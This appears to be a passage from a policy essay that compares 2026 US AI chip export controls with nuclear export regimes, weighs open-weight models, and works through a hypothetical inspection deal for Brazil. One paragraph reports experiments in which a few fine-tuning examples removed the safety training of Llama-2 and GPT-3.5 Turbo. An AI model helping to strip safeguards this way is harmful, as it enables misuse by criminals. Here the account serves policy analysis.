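BIS relies on companies to do most of the checking. Data centres have to find out who owns or controls their customers. If a customer refuses to share that information, BIS will presume that the supplier knew of a forbidden use, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences because BIS sees a higher risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. Shipments to some 40 other countries already needed them, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026).

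The rule may not survive in this form. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that renting out computing capacity fell outside export controls, and that it had asked Congress for the power to regulate such rentals. The public can comment until 18 January 2027.

The table compares these rules with the conditions that nuclear exporters set for countries without nuclear weapons.

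| | Nuclear exporters | American chip rules, December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who sets the terms | 48 governments, by consensus | One government |
| What the buyer gives up | Nuclear explosives, and any nuclear activity without safeguards | Large customers from China and other restricted countries |
| Who checks | IAEA inspectors | Suppliers and data centres, under BIS supervision |
| Control after the sale | Under American agreements, consent to enrich or reprocess | Limits on who may use the chips remotely |
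| Changes in the main terms | 1978, 1992, 2011 | Several since January 2025 |

Reactor and chip exporters both want sales, and both try to control what happens to their goods abroad. They differ mainly in what they ask of buyers. A country that buys a reactor renounces the bomb, while a country that buys chips can train nearly any model it likes, as long as it doesn't do so for a Chinese company. O'Keefe expected the nonproliferation part of Chips for Peace to begin as a modern CoCom, and so far that is the only part governments have built. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2025) finds no systematic mechanism for sharing AI's benefits. The complaint that nuclear suppliers act as a cartel would apply more strongly to a single government.

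One government can also act faster than 48 governments. Washington dealt with remote access about four years after its first chip controls, while nuclear exporters took 18 years after India's test to agree on full-scope safeguards. But that speed creates uncertainty for buyers. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) celebrates Israel and Qatar joining an American-led AI framework within two days of each other in January. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that in November, Israeli chip designers found they could not qualify for the "authorized" status open to their competitors in Taiwan. Israeli designers without prior approval faced immediate disruption.

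Enforcement is also uneven. In 2025 the US Justice Department broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, using false shipping papers to hide their destination.

### Models that anyone can download

A country that can download a capable model for free has less reason to accept conditions for access to one. The tiered rule restricted exports of certain closed models' weights but not of published weights, and the November rule dropped even that control. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model with open weights in January 2025 despite American restrictions on chips. A nuclear buyer needed a rival supplier willing to sell to it, whereas a single developer that publishes its weights makes them available to every country.

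Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting open-weight models would mostly hurt poorer countries. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, the sites where companies rent out computing power, and only 30 of those offer the processors that AI needs. The United States has about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's AI clusters, and China has about 15 percent. A government without such hardware can still download a smaller model, adapt it to local language and laws, and run it on ordinary servers without sending its citizens' data abroad.

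Gomes, who advises a Brazilian regional government, expects restrictions to push people towards smuggled chips, foreign clouds and unapproved tools that nobody audits. Chips are being smuggled, but some of the other evidence is thin. One survey found that 69 percent of organisations suspected or knew that their staff were using forbidden AI tools. This suggests that employees ignore office rules, but it doesn't show what a government would do if it lost access to open-weight models.

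Restriction could also harm safety research. Researchers who study how a model works internally need its weights, and outside experts cannot fully test safeguards that only the developer can reach. Gomes cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues used as few as ten examples to undo the safety training of Meta's open Llama-2 and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, at a cost of less than 20 cents for the latter. So some of this work is possible without weights, as long as a company allows outsiders to retrain its model.

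The same experiment is also the best evidence for the other side, because if ten examples can undo the safeguards, a criminal can do it as easily as a researcher. Britain's AI Security Institute found that a few dozen examples and a few minutes were enough. Gomes replies that closed models have the same flaw, which is true when a company lets customers retrain them. But that company can watch for abuse, refuse a customer or switch the service off, and nobody can do that with an open model that thousands of people have already copied.

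The case for access is stronger when a model gives an attacker little that a search engine wouldn't. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon should probably not be published, because nobody can undo its publication. Gomes proposes moving the controls into the hardware, with chips that can prove what they have been running and an institution like the IAEA to support them. That would help with large data centres, but it would take years to replace older chips, and small models already run on ordinary computers.

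Open-weight models weaken an offer of access to models much more than an offer of chips, because a government that downloads a model still needs hardware to run it, especially if it wants to serve millions of people or train a model of its own. But everyday use requires less and less hardware. The cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. A chip supplier therefore has the most leverage over countries that want to train models, and its leverage is declining over countries that only want to use them.

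### An offer to Brazil

Brazil is a useful test case because it is a middle-income country, needs American licences under the November rule, and has bargained with inspectors. Suppose a Brazilian public research centre wants to buy 2,000 H100 chips. The chips could perform 10²⁵ operations in about 145 days, enough to train a substantial model in Portuguese. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take about four years.

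The centre would need a licence. BIS would consider how effective Brazil's export controls are and how well Brazil cooperates with American enforcement, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). An American cloud company could put the same chips in São Paulo without a licence if it filed monthly reports.

Now suppose that Washington offers quick approval in exchange for inspection. No such offer exists, but Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, list the tools it would need. (They want them for a worldwide pause on the largest training runs.) A registry would record every chip, and paperwork would follow each one from the factory. The centre would check its customers' identities, and a remote test would confirm that the chips had not moved. Inspectors could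 visit to count them. Brazil would have three main options:

| | Gains | Losses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buy the chips and accept inspection | Can train its own models and keep data under Brazilian law | Shares customer details with outsiders and gives up large Chinese customers |
| Rent from an American cloud company | Gets computing power quickly, with nothing to build | Depends on the company's prices and on American policy |
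| Download open-weight models | Pays nothing for the models and accepts no conditions | Still needs hardware, and cannot train large models |

A public research centre would lose little by giving up Chinese customers. Under the limit, it could still rent them up to 750 of its 2,000 chips, or 37.5 percent. The limit would matter much more to a commercial data-centre company that wanted to rent to China. Some host governments are starting to collect information about data centres themselves. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

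Inspection need not be nearly as intrusive as it is under the Additional Protocol. A compromise like the one that let Brazil shield its centrifuges at Resende would allow inspectors to confirm how many chips there are and who rents them without seeing what the chips compute.

The bigger risk is that the terms will change. Brazil's centre would need replacement chips from the United States every few years, and the US government announced a worldwide system of chip export controls in January 2025 and abandoned it by May. Before agreeing, Brazil should ask for a guaranteed supply over several years and for inspectors from a neutral body. It could also ask for a clause like the one in the Emirates' nuclear agreement, which lets the buyer reopen the agreement if a neighbour gets better terms. Refusing might also hurt Brazil, since the Commerce Department has said it could restrict imports from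 countries that tolerate evasion of the rule.

If Brazil wants to train its own models, the offer is worth taking on those terms. If it only wants to use AI in schools and hospitals, it can download a model and run it on a few chips, so it would gain very little by accepting inspection.

Washington would get less restraint in return than it might think. The November rule would not stop the centre from training a model on its inspected chips and publishing the weights, which any company in China could then download. Only a commitment about the models themselves, like the safety rules in Chips for Peace, would cover that.
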